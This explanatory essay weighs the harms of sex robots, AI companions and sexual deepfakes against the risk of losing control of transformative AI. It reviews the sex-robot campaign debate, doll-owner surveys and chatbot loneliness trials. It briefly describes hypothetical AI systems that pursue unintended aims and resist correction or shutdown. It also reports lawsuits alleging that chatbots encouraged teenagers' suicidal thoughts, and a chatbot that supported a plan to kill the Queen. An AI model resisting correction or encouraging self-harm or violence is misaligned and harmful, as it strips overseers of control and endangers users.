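# Sex robots and transformative AI: how to rank a conspicuous harm against a larger, less certain one

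## What is being compared?

Artificial intelligence (AI) already harms some people and may harm many more. Sex robots, chatbots that act as lovers and faked sexual images of real people all provoke strong public reactions. People also worry that AI much more powerful than the systems most people use could transform the economy or, in the worst forecasts, kill most of humanity. Experts disagree about how likely such outcomes are and when they would happen. Citizens, lawmakers and engineers have limited attention and money, so they have to decide how much weight to give a conspicuous harm compared with a larger one that may never happen.

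A sex robot is a physical, human-shaped machine built for sexual use. Unlike a sex doll, it has some movement, speech or responsiveness. One example is an AI doll released in February 2026 by Jiggly Joy, a manufacturer in Guangdong, China. According to Business Insider's *We Were Promised Sex Robots by 2026. Where Are They?* (2026), it can smile, talk, wave and turn its neck.

An AI companion is a chatbot or avatar that people use for friendship, romance or sexual talk, and it has no body. The two products are easy to confuse because some owners combine them. Business Insider interviewed Adam Davis, who owns three identical silicone dolls, all named Lara, and uses a chatbot from the company Kindroid on his laptop as Lara's voice. Davis therefore has sex dolls and an AI companion, but no sex robot. He would like one, but finds current models about as appealing as "a big Roomba".

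A sexual deepfake is a sexual image or video of a real person, made or altered with AI without that person's consent. In January 2024, sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread across the social network X, where one post drew tens of millions of views before the company took it down.

Transformative AI means AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The term refers only to the size of the change, which could be good or bad. No AI system has yet had an effect that large, so any example is hypothetical. One would be AI that does most of the world's scientific research and produces several decades' worth of inventions in a few years.

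Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI kills a large share of humanity or permanently removes humanity's control over its future, with extinction as the extreme case. In the usual example, loss of control, companies and governments hand more and more decisions to AI systems, the systems turn out to pursue aims nobody intended, and people can no longer correct them or switch them off. Estimates of the probability differ enormously.

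### Sex robots on sale in 2026

Academic usage is slightly stricter than the definition above. Masterson and Robert, of the University of Michigan, use a definition that requires mechanised movement and embedded AI as well as sexual use, which would exclude a doll that only talks. The machines that qualify are mostly dolls with a few moving parts. Harmony, the American product at the centre of the academic chapter *Guys and Dolls* (2020), consists of a doll's body, a robotic head and an app.

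Sex robots still cannot walk. Jiggly Joy's sales director told Business Insider that the company's doll is too heavy to walk safely. Some customers of RealDoll, apparently the only Western maker left from the wave of publicity in the late 2010s, take their dolls on dates and wheel them into the cinema. Another maker, Evas Doll, offers motorised legs that lift and spread on a spoken command, but they are available on only two models and need mains power, according to the trade site SEXTECHGUIDE's *Evas Doll Gives Its Sex Dolls Voice-Controlled Robot Legs* (2026). Somnia Lab is paying motion-capture actors to teach its Model L more than 100 sexual positions. The entry-level version will have four positions and will not walk, according to SEXTECHGUIDE's *Somnia Lab Sex Robot Model L* (2026). The company promises it for 2027, but the pre-order button was disabled in September 2026.

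Makers have put more of their recent effort into conversation. The Chinese firm WMDoll began connecting its dolls to large language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) in December 2024, and in 2025 it released a line with a choice of eight personalities. The business writer 余 (2026) praises the dolls' memory in *中国AI情趣娃娃，成了全球抢手货*, which relies heavily on the company's own sales pages. Philipp Fussenegger, co-founder of a Berlin brothel that rents out dolls, looked at the AI models of one of his Chinese suppliers and told Business Insider that deep conversation was impossible and that the memory did not work properly. A distributor in Hong Kong said that some prototype heads lost the suction motor in the mouth to make room for the voice.

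Prices vary by a factor of ten or more. WMDoll's AI line costs $1,500 to $2,000, plus $100 to $200 a month for conversation, as 余 reports, so a year of conversation costs about as much as the doll. If the owner stops paying, the doll loses its memory of past conversations. Jiggly Joy charges $3,000. RealDoll's next robots will cost around $22,000, share one memory between doll, app and handheld toys, and refuse sex until the buyer has learned about consent, according to SEXTECHGUIDE's *RealDoll's New AI Sex Robots Have Memory and Boundaries* (2026). Neil McArthur, a philosopher at the University of Manitoba who studies sex technology, told Business Insider that the machines had become "cheaper, but not better" after comparing those at the same Las Vegas trade fair in 2019 and 2024.

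Few people seem to buy sex robots. Jiggly Joy says it sells about 21 AI dolls a month. Intima LLC appears to be the company behind RealDoll, since Sue Ennis heads both. Its parent, Realbotix (2026), reported that Intima took in $222,000 from all its products from April to June 2026, compared with $595,000 in the same months of 2025, when it was working through a backlog of old orders. Even if the entire $222,000 had come from robots at $22,000 each, Intima would have sold only ten in those three months.

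Superinteressante's *A expectativa sobre os robôs sexuais foi superestimada*, a Brazilian magazine article from about 2023, gives a much larger figure of 56,000 sex robots sold worldwide each year, which it traces to a survey by Bedbible, a website that reviews sex toys. In the same survey, 17.4 per cent of people said they had owned a sex robot or had sex with one, which is very hard to believe. Realbotix puts worldwide sales of humanoid robots of every kind at roughly 13,000 in 2025. The two counts may define their products differently, but the gap is wide enough to justify not using the Bedbible figure, and no reliable global total exists.

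Some lifelike robots fall just outside the definition because they are not built for sex. The Chinese company UBTech says it took more than 13,300 pre-orders for its U1, a companion robot with soft skin and a starting price of 119,800 yuan. The U1 is not designed for intimate relations "for now", the company said in The Straits Times' *Chinese firm sells hyper-real, ‘always loyal’ humanoid robots*. Realbotix began as RealDoll (Mitchell, 2026, *Realbotix makes transition from novelty to embodied AI*) and now markets robots for customer service. Its full-body models start at $95,000 and look much like high-end sex robots, but the company firmly rejected that use when a reporter asked, according to heise online's *Realbotix* (2026). A software update and some new parts could bring either product within the definition, and the U1's pre-orders far exceed any documented sales of sex robots.

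### Near, far and vivid

People who argue about AI often sort its harms into "near-term" and "long-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that these labels bundle four things together:

- capability, meaning whether the harm comes from current AI or from much more advanced systems;
- timing of impact, meaning whether society feels the effects at once or far into the future;
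- certainty, meaning how well anyone understands the harm and how speculative it is;
- extremity, meaning how large the harm could be.

Each is a matter of degree, and they don't always go together. For instance, the Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring system that counted non-Dutch nationality as a warning sign when selecting childcare-benefit claims for fraud checks. This was part of a scandal in which officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents. The problem would usually be called "near-term" because the software was unremarkable and the damage immediate, but Prunkl and Whittlestone point out that injustices from current algorithms could have long-lasting and even irreversible consequences for inequality. Researchers who assume that old technology has only short-lived effects will tend to miss these consequences.

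Certainty and extremity, on the other hand, are hard to combine, because anyone who wants to work on the largest possible harms usually has to accept weaker evidence. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that this tension drives much of the hostility between the two camps. The bundled labels make the hostility worse, because they let people answer an argument that nobody made. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. But Bostrom was mainly concerned with how extreme the harm could be, and Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that his case never depended on such AI arriving soon.

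The four dimensions leave out salience, which is how readily a harm comes to mind and holds attention, regardless of its size or likelihood. Salience depends on the audience as well as the harm, and sex robots show why it should be considered separately. About a decade ago, a viral tabloid article predicted that by 2025 women would be having more sex with robots than with men. A YouGov poll that followed up on the story found that one in four American men would consider sex with a robot, according to Business Insider. Campaigners called for a ban in 2015. By 2020, academics had published about a hundred works on sex robots, but there was almost no data on people who had used one.

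The table places four cases on all five dimensions. The placements are rough judgements, and people who know a case well might change some of them.

| Case | Capability | Timing of impact | Certainty | Extremity | Salience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex robots | Current, and limited | Mostly still to come, since few people own one | Low: effects unproven | Small at present sales | High |
| Sexual deepfakes | Current | Now | High: identifiable victims | Severe for the victim, far short of a threat to humanity | High |
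| Algorithmic discrimination | Current, often simple | Now, and possibly lasting | High in documented cases | Moderate for each person, large in total | Lower |
| Loss of control over AI | More advanced than today's, by a disputed margin | Future, date disputed | Disputed | Very large, up to extinction | Uneven: a familiar film plot with no victim to picture |

For ranking, a present harm is one that already has identifiable victims. Algorithmic discrimination is a present harm, though it gets comparatively little attention. A harm can also get a great deal of attention before it has identifiable victims, as with sex robots. Sexual deepfakes get attention and already have victims, but the evidence that they hurt people does not carry over to sex robots, so it is a mistake to treat the two as a single "AI and sex" problem.

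Much of the fear about sex robots concerns a convincing, mobile machine that nobody sells yet, just as the fear of losing control of AI concerns technology that doesn't exist yet. The difference is how bad things would be if each fear came true.

### Three meanings of "priority"

Even people who agree on every entry in the table can disagree about priorities, because the word covers three different questions.

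The simplest question is which harm is worse. When outcomes are uncertain, the standard measure is expected harm, the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. A one per cent chance of a million deaths has an expected harm of 10,000 deaths. It is hard to know whether expected harm should settle the question when the probability is tiny or disputed.

A funder with a budget has to answer a different question, which is which harm deserves the next unit of effort. That depends on marginal value, the good that one more unit of money, time or attention would do. Marginal value depends in turn on tractability (how much of the problem a given increase in effort would solve) and neglectedness (how little effort the problem now receives for its size). Suppose, hypothetically, that A has an expected harm of 1,000 units and B has 50. If another million dollars would remove either 0.01% of A or 2%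 of B, it would prevent 0.1 units of harm if spent on A and 1 unit if spent on B, so it should go to B even though A is twenty times worse. If the same sum could remove 1% of A, it would prevent 10 units and should go to A instead.

Much of the scepticism about advanced AI concerns this second question. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Prunkl and Whittlestone read the remark as a doubt that anyone can work on the problem productively now. Someone could share that doubt and still think loss of control is by far the worse of the two harms. The doubt also weakens if researchers find useful work to do.

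The last question is what a particular person or body should work on, which depends partly on their skills, legal powers and existing duties. Prunkl and Whittlestone cite a group of scholars who chose to study AI's medium-term effects because their expertise was most relevant there and because others had paid those effects less attention. Moral commitments can also decide the answer. Someone who believes that the worst-off come first has a reason to work on AI and social justice, however certain or extreme the harms are. A police unit that investigates image abuse has officers, powers and open cases suited to sexual deepfakes, but no means of making advanced AI controllable. It should carry on with those cases, but doing so doesn't mean it considers deepfakes the worse harm.

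## Are sex robots as bad as killer robots?

Two academics, Kathleen Richardson (De Montfort University) and Erik Billing (University of Skövde), launched the Campaign Against Sex Robots in September 2015. They modelled it on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants governments to ban fully autonomous weapons, robots that select and attack people without a human operator, before they come into use. Shortly before the launch, the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, had published an open letter from AI and robotics researchers opposing the same weapons. By modelling their campaign on one against weapons, Richardson and Billing invited people to compare sex robots with killer robots.

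Prostitution was central to the campaign to ban sex robots from the start. *Campaign launched to ban sex robots* (Turco-Williams, 2015) quoted a statement on the campaign's website that the development of sex robots showed "the immense horrors still present in the world of prostitution".

### The argument from prostitution

Richardson, in *The Asymmetrical ‘Relationship’*, the campaign's position paper, took aim at David Levy, whose 2007 book *Love and Sex with Robots* compared buying a sex robot with paying a prostitute. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

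1. A man who buys sex treats the seller as a thing. He ignores what she feels, or imagines that she feels what he wants her to feel.
2. He can do this because prostitution encourages him to switch off his empathy, which normally stops people from hurting each other.
3. Levy's sex robot reproduces this relationship. The owner pays, and the machine has no wishes for him to consider.
4. People build their ideas about gender and power into machines, so a sex robot is not a neutral outlet for fantasy. It will reinforce relationships in which only one side counts as a person.
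5. Roboticists should therefore oppose sex robots, as many already oppose killer robots.

The parallel predates Richardson. Levy and Hugh Loebner, who funded a well-known chatbot prize, also wrote a paper titled "Robot prostitutes as alternatives to human sex workers". Richardson supported her claims about buyers with interviews with men who pay for sex, one of whom compared it to choosing a girlfriend from a catalogue. She had much less evidence that robots would make men treat women worse.

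Levy had suggested that sex robots could reduce prostitution. Richardson replied that dolls and vibrators were already on sale and that prostitution had not declined. She cited figures in which the share of men who said they had paid for sex rose from 5.6 per cent in 1990 to 8.8 per cent in 2000. The figures show that substitutes had not ended the trade, but they can't show what men would have done without dolls, because the internet also spread during that decade and Richardson herself blames it for expanding the sex industry.

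Richardson was often asked why anyone should care about sex robots if they are only things. In *Sex Robot Matters* (2016), she agreed that machines aren't human, but argued that if a practice is wrong between humans, it is also wrong to extend it to machines. She thinks arguments for sex robots confuse people with property, as Aristotle did when he described a slave as a living tool. She also wrote that "there are really no sex robots" yet, and that her concern was with the ideas behind the machines. That makes her argument less dependent on the technology, but it raises the question of why a campaign about those ideas should target robots.

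### Two replies from September 2015

Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, took up that question in *Sex and death among the robots*, a post on the Uehiro Centre's blog. He wrote it after reading about the campaign and about South Korean gun turrets on the same day. He had signed the open letter against autonomous weapons but said he would not sign a similar one against sex robots.

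Sandberg's main reason was that a killer robot harms its victim directly. Even a justified killing is bad for the person who dies. Sex with a robot has no obvious victim, and any harm to other people would come through social norms or the user's psychology. He pointed out that books, computer games or dating apps could in theory have the same effect. A successful ban on sex robots might therefore change nothing, while other ways of helping sex workers or changing attitudes to women might do far more.

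He proposed two questions for any future campaign: would the bad act happen less often if governments banned the robot, and would another remedy work better? On this basis he would ban robots built for torture or crime. A reply under the post, apparently his, notes that the bans on landmines and biological weapons have had some success, though neither is perfect.

On 17 September, in *In defence of sex machines*, Kate Devlin, a computer scientist at Goldsmiths, University of London, argued that fear of a technology in its infancy was a reason to shape it rather than ban it. She shared some of Richardson's misgivings, writing that men had designed sex robots for men and that a discussion of gender in robotics was long overdue. But she saw a machine as a blank slate, which designers could give a different form or no gender at all. She also saw possible uses in therapy, including for sex offenders,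 subject to ethical checks.

### Richardson's answer and the pornography comparison

Richardson answered Sandberg at a conference in Aarhus in October 2016 with a talk called *Are Sex Robots as Bad as Killer Robots?*, listed in the proceedings as *Are Sex Robots as Bad as Killing Robots?* (2016). In her abstract, she asked whether sex robots were really harmless, and how far challenging them would threaten male power, given that men are the main buyers of women's and children's bodies. She also asked how gender politics, in a field that men overwhelmingly dominate, affects which technologies people consider ethically problematic.

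This is a reasonable worry, since researchers may underrate a harm that rarely happens to people like them. But it doesn't rebut Sandberg's argument, because whether a ban would work doesn't depend on the gender of the person assessing it. Devlin, who is a woman, reached much the same conclusion.

Richardson and Sandberg were also answering different questions. Richardson's abstract gives the title of Sandberg's post as "Are sex robots as bad as killer robots?", but the post's actual subtitle was "when should we campaign to ban robots?" Someone could believe that the objectification of women does more damage than autonomous weapons and still agree with Sandberg that banning sex robots would do little to reduce it.

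One commenter under the post thought Sandberg had chosen the wrong comparison. The commenter argued that the campaign had more in common with feminist campaigns against pornography, and that Sandberg had missed this by describing it as an attempt to make people nicer to each other. A reply, again apparently Sandberg's, agreed that it looked more like an anti-porn campaign than a campaign against robots.

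John Danaher, a legal scholar at the National University of Ireland, Galway, explains in *Building better sex robots* why the change of comparison affects the argument about directness. Some feminists claim that pornography causes harm by changing how men behave, but studies of this effect have had conflicting results. The lawyer Catharine MacKinnon claimed instead that pornography *is* a harm to women because it silences and subordinates them. Philosophers have defended her view by comparing pornography to a judge's verdict. A judge changes someone's legal status by declaring them guilty, and pornography may likewise have enough social authority to set the rules for sex.

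If the same were true of sex robots, making and selling them would already wrong women, and Sandberg could no longer call the harm indirect. But someone would have to show that sex robots have that authority, which is hard to believe when so few people own them, although their publicity reaches far more people. Danaher compares Richardson to MacKinnon but thinks Richardson relies on both kinds of claim at once. He favors building better sex robots and involving more women in designing them, following the example of feminists who make their own pornography. He notes that the maker of a robot called Samantha, aware of feminist criticism, intended to let it refuse sex. Buyers may still prefer a robot that never refuses.

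### Direct, irreversible harm

The fullest reply to the campaign was *Should we campaign against sex robots?*, a 2017 book chapter by Danaher, Earp and Sandberg. They first argued that the campaign's aim was unclear. Asking manufacturers to think about ethics requires only a plausible concern, whereas banning a product for private use before it exists requires very strong evidence. The campaign's materials pointed towards a ban, but in one news report Richardson said both that people should simply examine what it means to create sex robots and that there should be a ban. They speculated that the call for a ban attracted the media, while the milder request was easier to defend.

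Danaher and colleagues also thought the analogy was weak. Research on sex work suggests that only a minority of clients are violent, and that regular clients and workers often respect each other. Even if some clients treat workers as objects, people also ignore the feelings of massage therapists and carpenters, and nobody proposes to abolish those jobs. Danaher and colleagues accept that sex work may differ from those jobs in morally important ways, but they argue that a serious defect in a relationship is usually a reason to regulate it.

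Manufacturers don't have to follow Levy's model either. The maker of the robot Roxxxy advertised a "Frigid Farah" personality that resisted the user's advances. A regulator could forbid that setting and require every robot to signal consent, without banning sex robots. Any restriction would also have drawbacks. Robots might give pleasure to people who can't find partners, including some disabled people, and enforcement could intrude on private life. After a Canadian court set a new test for obscenity, mainstream pornography kept flourishing while material for sexual minorities suffered.

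People object that autonomous weapons may pick the wrong targets, kill without a responsible person making the decision, and harm people directly. Danaher and colleagues argued that none of these objections applies well to sex robots. A faulty sex robot could injure someone, but safety standards can deal with that, and a sex robot doesn't need to be morally responsible for its actions. They thought the crucial difference was that autonomous weapons do "direct and irreversible" harm, while the alleged harms of sex robots are "speculative, indirect and in principle reversible".

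The contrast is broadly sound. Killing is a direct harm, but a ban on autonomous weapons saves lives only if they would kill more people than the soldiers they replace. They might be more selective than soldiers, or they might make commanders readier to attack because none of their own troops would die. The chapter raises both possibilities and treats a campaign against killer robots as justified only for the sake of argument.

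Whether the harm is reversible also depends on whether one looks at a society or a person. A society's attitudes can change back, though Danaher himself writes elsewhere that it will take more than better sex robots to reverse centuries of gender inequality. But if using a robot did lead a man to assault a woman, nothing could undo the assault. The case for a ban is weak mainly for lack of evidence that this happens.

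### What became of the campaign

Levy's conference on love and sex with robots was due to be held in Malaysia in November 2015, but the organisers cancelled it after officials there objected. Danaher and colleagues doubt that the campaign caused the cancellation, its most visible early success.

Much of what is known about its later influence comes from De Montfort University's *The Ethics of Sex Robots and Harms to Women and Girls*. The university submitted this document to the UK's national assessment of research, so it had an incentive to present that influence favourably. The document reports that women's groups in four countries took up the issue and that Richardson gave evidence for an American bill against child sex dolls. A group in Houston, Texas, also used her arguments in a petition against a sex-doll brothel, and the petition gained more than 13,000 supporters.

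In 2021 the organisation became the Campaign Against Porn Robots. Richardson and Odlind (2022), in *Man-Made Women*, argue that sex is a mutual act between human beings, so nobody can have sex with an object, and they class the machines as pornography. The campaign had in effect adopted the comparison made by Sandberg's commenter. An academic group that grew out of the campaign also studies deepfakes, virtual pornography, hologram girlfriends and surrogacy. This wider scope partly answers Sandberg's objection that other technologies could do the same damage. The biography in TU Wien's *Kathleen Richardson*, which mentions her 2025 book *Sex Robots: The End of Love*, still uses the campaign's old name.

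### Applying the test to transformative AI

Killer robots are usually a better target for a campaign than sex robots by the chapter's criteria, so there was no need to decide which criterion matters most. Transformative AI is harder to rank because the harm people fear most from it is speculative and irreversible. The table extends the comparison to loss of control over AI, which the chapter does not cover.

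| Criterion | Sex robots | Killer robots | Loss of control over AI | For AI, this points towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | Speculative | They would kill, but the net effect is disputed | Speculative | Waiting for evidence |
| Directness | Indirect | Direct | Depends on how control is lost | Either side |
| Reversibility | Reversible in principle | Irreversible for the dead | Irreversible | Acting early |
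| Benefits lost through a ban | Pleasure and sexual access for some | Possibly fewer deaths in war | Potentially very large | Regulation short of a ban |
| People with a stake | Mainly the user, unless attitudes spread | Society, since states use them | Everyone, including people who never use AI | Public control |

Reversibility matters because waiting is riskier when a harm can't be undone. For sex robots, Danaher and colleagues recommend more research and close observation before anyone considers a ban. That works if society can notice the harm and then correct it. If people permanently lose control of AI, they will notice the harm too late to correct it. Devlin's advice to shape a technology also depends on people keeping control of it. She wrote that machines are what people make them, "at least, for now", and that losing that control would be a different set of problems.

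The uncertainty supports the opposite conclusion. People can imagine almost any technology leading to permanent disaster, so the possibility of irreversible harm can't be enough to justify a ban. Danaher and colleagues similarly argue that the mere possibility of misuse is never a sufficient reason to reject a technology.

Judging by directness gives no clear answer, because people could lose control of AI in more than one way. If an AI system pursued aims nobody intended and resisted correction, the technology itself would cause the harm, as with a killer robot. The harm would be less direct if companies and governments gradually handed their decisions over to AI, since it would result from a long series of human choices. Sandberg would then have reason to look for other remedies.

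An indirect harm can still justify a ban. Chlorofluorocarbons, the gases once common in fridges and spray cans, harmed people only by thinning the ozone layer, which let through more ultraviolet light and raised the risk of skin cancer. Governments phased them out because the gases were a main cause of the damage and removing them would reduce it. How direct a harm is matters mostly as a clue to whether a ban would work, and Sandberg's two questions are a plainer way to judge that.

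The chapter's point about unclear aims may be the most useful one for transformative AI. A campaign might call for safety tests, a temporary pause or a permanent ban. The more it asks people to give up, the stronger its evidence needs to be, so a risk too uncertain to justify a ban could still justify tests. Even if opponents show that a ban is unjustified, the risk may still deserve attention.

The criteria leave out size and probability. A single killing and a massacre are both direct and irreversible. A one-in-ten chance of losing control of AI would also get the same entries in the table as a one-in-a-million chance, though few people would respond to both the same way.

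## How much harm do sex robots, AI companions and sexual deepfakes do?

When Danaher and colleagues called the harms of sex robots speculative in 2017, there was hardly any research even on sex doll owners. Psychologists have since surveyed several hundred doll owners, but robot owners are still too rare to study. Research on AI companions has moved faster and includes randomised trials. The main uncertainty about sexual deepfakes is how many people they affect.

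### Sex dolls and attitudes to women

Richardson feared that sex robots would reinforce relationships in which only one side counts as a person. Harper, Lievesley and Wanless (2022) came closest to testing this fear in *Exploring the psychological characteristics and risk-related cognitions of individuals*, which compared 158 men who owned adult-like sex dolls with 135 men who owned none. They found the owners through online forums and paid the non-owners £2.40 each through Prolific, a survey recruitment website.

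Each man read five descriptions of rape, sexual assault or sexual harassment and imagined himself as the perpetrator. He then rated how aroused he would be, whether he would do the same and how much he would enjoy it. On a scale from 1 to 7, owners averaged 1.74 and non-owners 1.82. The difference of 0.08 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's scores typically vary) is too small to tell apart from chance.

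Owners did have somewhat worse attitudes to women. They scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on seeing women as sex objects and on sexual entitlement. The gap was almost as large for believing that women are "unknowable". These gaps were between 0.15 and 0.25 of a point on five-point scales. The entitlement result is the least reliable, because men's answers to the questions on that scale were not very consistent with each other.

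The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, that doll owners scored *lower* on willingness to commit sexual aggression. That result appears only in a statistical model that uses 20 characteristics to predict who owns a doll. Among men who were alike on the other 19, each extra point on the aggression scale went with roughly half the odds of owning a doll. But those 19 include entitlement and fantasies about coercive sex, which dolls might change, so holding them constant could hide part of any effect. The simple comparison is a better guide to whether doll owners as a group are more dangerous than other men, and it shows no clear difference.

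If a small minority of men commit most sexual violence, average scores may also miss the men who matter most. Owners' scores varied more than non-owners', with a standard deviation of 1.12 against 0.82. Since most men scored near the bottom of the scale, the wider spread suggests that a few owners scored well above the rest.

### Do dolls incite aggression or replace it?

In *The threat 'porn tech' poses to our shared humanity*, Esther (2026) argues that sex robots will make men more violent. Esther is a survivor of prostitution and the policy adviser at the campaign group Nordic Model Now!. She points out that a man can do things to a robot that would kill or seriously injure a woman, and thinks this puts the women he has sex with at risk. She offers no data on people who use dolls or robots. The opposite theory is that dolls give men with violent desires a harmless outlet. Harper and colleagues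 set out both theories and add a third, that dolls meet sexual or emotional needs without affecting the risk.

Their survey can't distinguish between the three, because men choose whether to buy a doll. For example, it would show the same average of 1.74 on the aggression scale whether owning a doll had raised the buyers' average from 1.5 or lowered it from 2.0.

The two groups also differed in other ways. About a fifth of the owners were separated or divorced, compared with 3 per cent of the non-owners, and most owners lived in the United States while most non-owners lived in Britain. The owners had also volunteered after reading an advertisement that presented the survey as a check on whether society's beliefs about doll ownership were accurate, which gave them a reason to make a good impression. Harper and colleagues accept that their results are correlational, but they also argue that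 the direction of the correlations would rule out a direct effect of owning a doll. The example above shows that such an effect is still possible.

Jeanne Desbuleux and Johannes Fuss compared owners with each other instead. They surveyed 217 owners. About half regarded the doll as a partner and half as a sex toy. Owners who saw their dolls as more human tended to have more negative attitudes towards women. Culture Reframed, a campaign group, highlights the study because manufacturers are trying to make sex robots more lifelike than dolls. But the results could also mean that men who already resent women are more likely to want a doll as a partner. Desbuleux told PsyPost (2022) that long-term studies were "strongly needed" to clarify what causes what.

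The main support for the outlet theory comes from users' accounts. The review *Child-like sex dolls* describes an online survey in which doll users said they had masturbated less and watched less pornography since they started using dolls. Users attracted to children reported a larger drop in compulsive sexual behaviour than other users. The respondents were relying on memory and had an obvious interest in keeping dolls legal.

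*Exploring the Ownership of Child-Like Sex Dolls* (Harper and Lievesley, 2022) compared 85 owners of such dolls with 120 non-owners. Owners said that hypothetical scenes of abuse would arouse them less than non-owners said, but also that they would enjoy them more. The two groups reported similar levels of sexual offending. According to *Do child-like sex dolls increase or decrease the risk of harm?*, a summary from Nottingham Trent University, where Harper and Lievesley work, the results offer no clear evidence that the dolls raise or lower the risk. People attracted only to adults were slightly more common among the owners, which might partly explain the lower arousal.

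Researchers could get much closer to an answer by questioning buyers before the doll arrives and again a year later, and by following similar men who don't buy one. Until somebody does this, we have no good reason to be confident that dolls incite aggression or that they prevent it.

Users also report benefits. *Child-like sex dolls* reports that roughly half of surveyed users see their doll as a partner, and that these users describe emotional attachment and better mental health. An earlier survey of 52 owners, covered in the review *Design, Use, and Effects of Sex Dolls and Sex Robots*, found no sign that their mental health was below average. For some disabled people, technology may be the only sexual outlet, according to *Do People Dream of Sex with Androids?*, though constant use could isolate them further. This evidence has the same weakness as the evidence for harm, because satisfied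 owners are probably the most likely to join a forum and answer a survey.

Dolls are much more common than robots. In a 2016 German survey of 2,000 people, 9 per cent of men and 2 per cent of women said they had used a sex doll. A robot that talks and responds might affect its owner more strongly than a doll, for better or worse, but nobody seems to have measured this.

### AI companions and loneliness

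Far more people use AI companions, including many children. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a nationally representative survey in which roughly three-quarters of American teenagers had used one, and more than half used one at least a few times a month. Romance seems to be a small part of this use. When Zhang and colleagues asked users of Character.AI, a popular app for talking to invented characters, to describe their relationship with chatbots, about 42 per cent described a supportive companion and under 4 per cent a romantic or intimate partner.

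The usual worry is that AI companions make people lonelier by replacing friends. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab looked for such effects in a four-week trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They randomly assigned 981 people to nine groups and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Participants typed, spoke to a neutral voice or spoke to a more expressive one. For each of these three formats, one group was asked to have personal conversations, one was asked to have impersonal ones and one could talk about anything.

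The differences between the groups were tiny. People who used either voice ended up slightly less lonely than people who typed, by 0.03 to 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4, and slightly less dependent on the chatbot. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, by 0.03, but less dependent. Even these figures need some caution, because Fang and colleagues adjusted them for the time each person spent chatting, which the type of chatbot affected. People averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text and 6.16 with the expressive voice. Adjusting for something that the treatment changed can bring back the biases that random assignment is meant to remove.

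Across the whole trial, people became slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot or something else, such as the holidays, caused these changes.

The trial's most worrying finding is that people who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how long to chat, so loneliness may have led them to chat more. Even the heaviest user averaged only 28 minutes a day, and most participants had never used a companion app, so we can learn little from the trial about someone who spends every evening with an AI girlfriend. Four of the researchers worked for OpenAI. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) explains that the team registered its main questions in advance, which makes it harder to pick convenient results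 afterwards, but those questions covered voice and subject matter, not heavy use.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 adults either to chat with Replika, a companion app, or to play word games as a control group, for at least ten minutes a day. After 21 days, they found no significant difference between the groups in social health or relationships.

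They also found that people who saw Replika as more humanlike reported a bigger impact on their relationships with family and friends. The score reflected only the size of the impact, whether good or bad, so a person who thought Replika had helped a great deal got the same score as one who thought it had done equally great damage.

There is some evidence that AI companions relieve loneliness in the short term. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports a week-long experiment that measured loneliness before and after each daily session, and people felt less lonely after chatting. Loneliness also fell in the control group, perhaps because people found the daily check-ins caring. After chatting, participants were significantly less lonely than the control group on four of the seven days. People who feel better straight after a conversation could still have fewer friends a year later.

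Zhang and colleagues studied that longer period by surveying 1,182 Character.AI users and reaching 439 of them again about 12 months later. People who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Both links were weak. An increase of one standard deviation in intensity went with a fall of 0.17 standard deviations in time spent with people, and a fall of one standard deviation in that time went with a fall of about 0.14 standard deviations in well-being. Multiplying the two gives an associated loss of well-being of roughly 0.02 standard deviations, which is too small to notice in daily life.

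Zhang and colleagues read this as a sign that chatbots displace human contact. But they measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being at the same follow-up, so people who became unhappy might have withdrawn from their friends first and turned to chatbots afterwards. Almost two-thirds of the original group also didn't return, and they may have fared better or worse than those who did. Companies hold most of the better data, and *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) attributes the small number of studies to researchers' limited access to it.

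### The deaths and lawsuits

Several American families believe that chatbots contributed to their children's deaths. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer III died by suicide. She alleged that the app had drawn him into an emotional and sexual relationship with a chatbot and had failed to protect him when he talked about suicide. A federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed in May 2025, and in January 2026 the company and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death.

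Nobody disputes that these boys died or that they had long conversations with chatbots, but people disagree about whether they would have lived without the chatbots. A judge can let a claim proceed without deciding whether it is true, and a settlement ends a case without a verdict on what caused the death.

A similar problem arises in a criminal case that Esther mentions. A young man broke into Windsor Castle and said he wanted to kill the Queen, after exchanging more than 5,000 messages with an AI companion that supported his plan. In October 2023 he received a nine-year prison sentence. We can't tell from the messages whether he would have gone there without the chatbot's encouragement.

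The trials can't rule out a rare but terrible effect. If a companion led one user in 10,000 to attempt suicide, the expected number of attempts in a trial with 981 people would be about 0.1, so there would most likely be none, while an app with ten million users would cause 1,000 attempts. The trials also provide little evidence about teenagers, since Guingrich and Graziano recruited only adults and Fang and colleagues' participants had an average age of 40.

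Counting deaths among users doesn't show how many deaths companions cause either. When most teenagers have used a companion, some of those who die by suicide will have used one even if companions have no effect. Investigators need to know whether suicide is more common among users than among similar teenagers who don't use companions, or to find strong evidence in the conversations. The transcripts may well justify safeguards before there is a reliable estimate of deaths, because stopping a chatbot from encouraging suicide has little downside.

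### Sexual deepfakes

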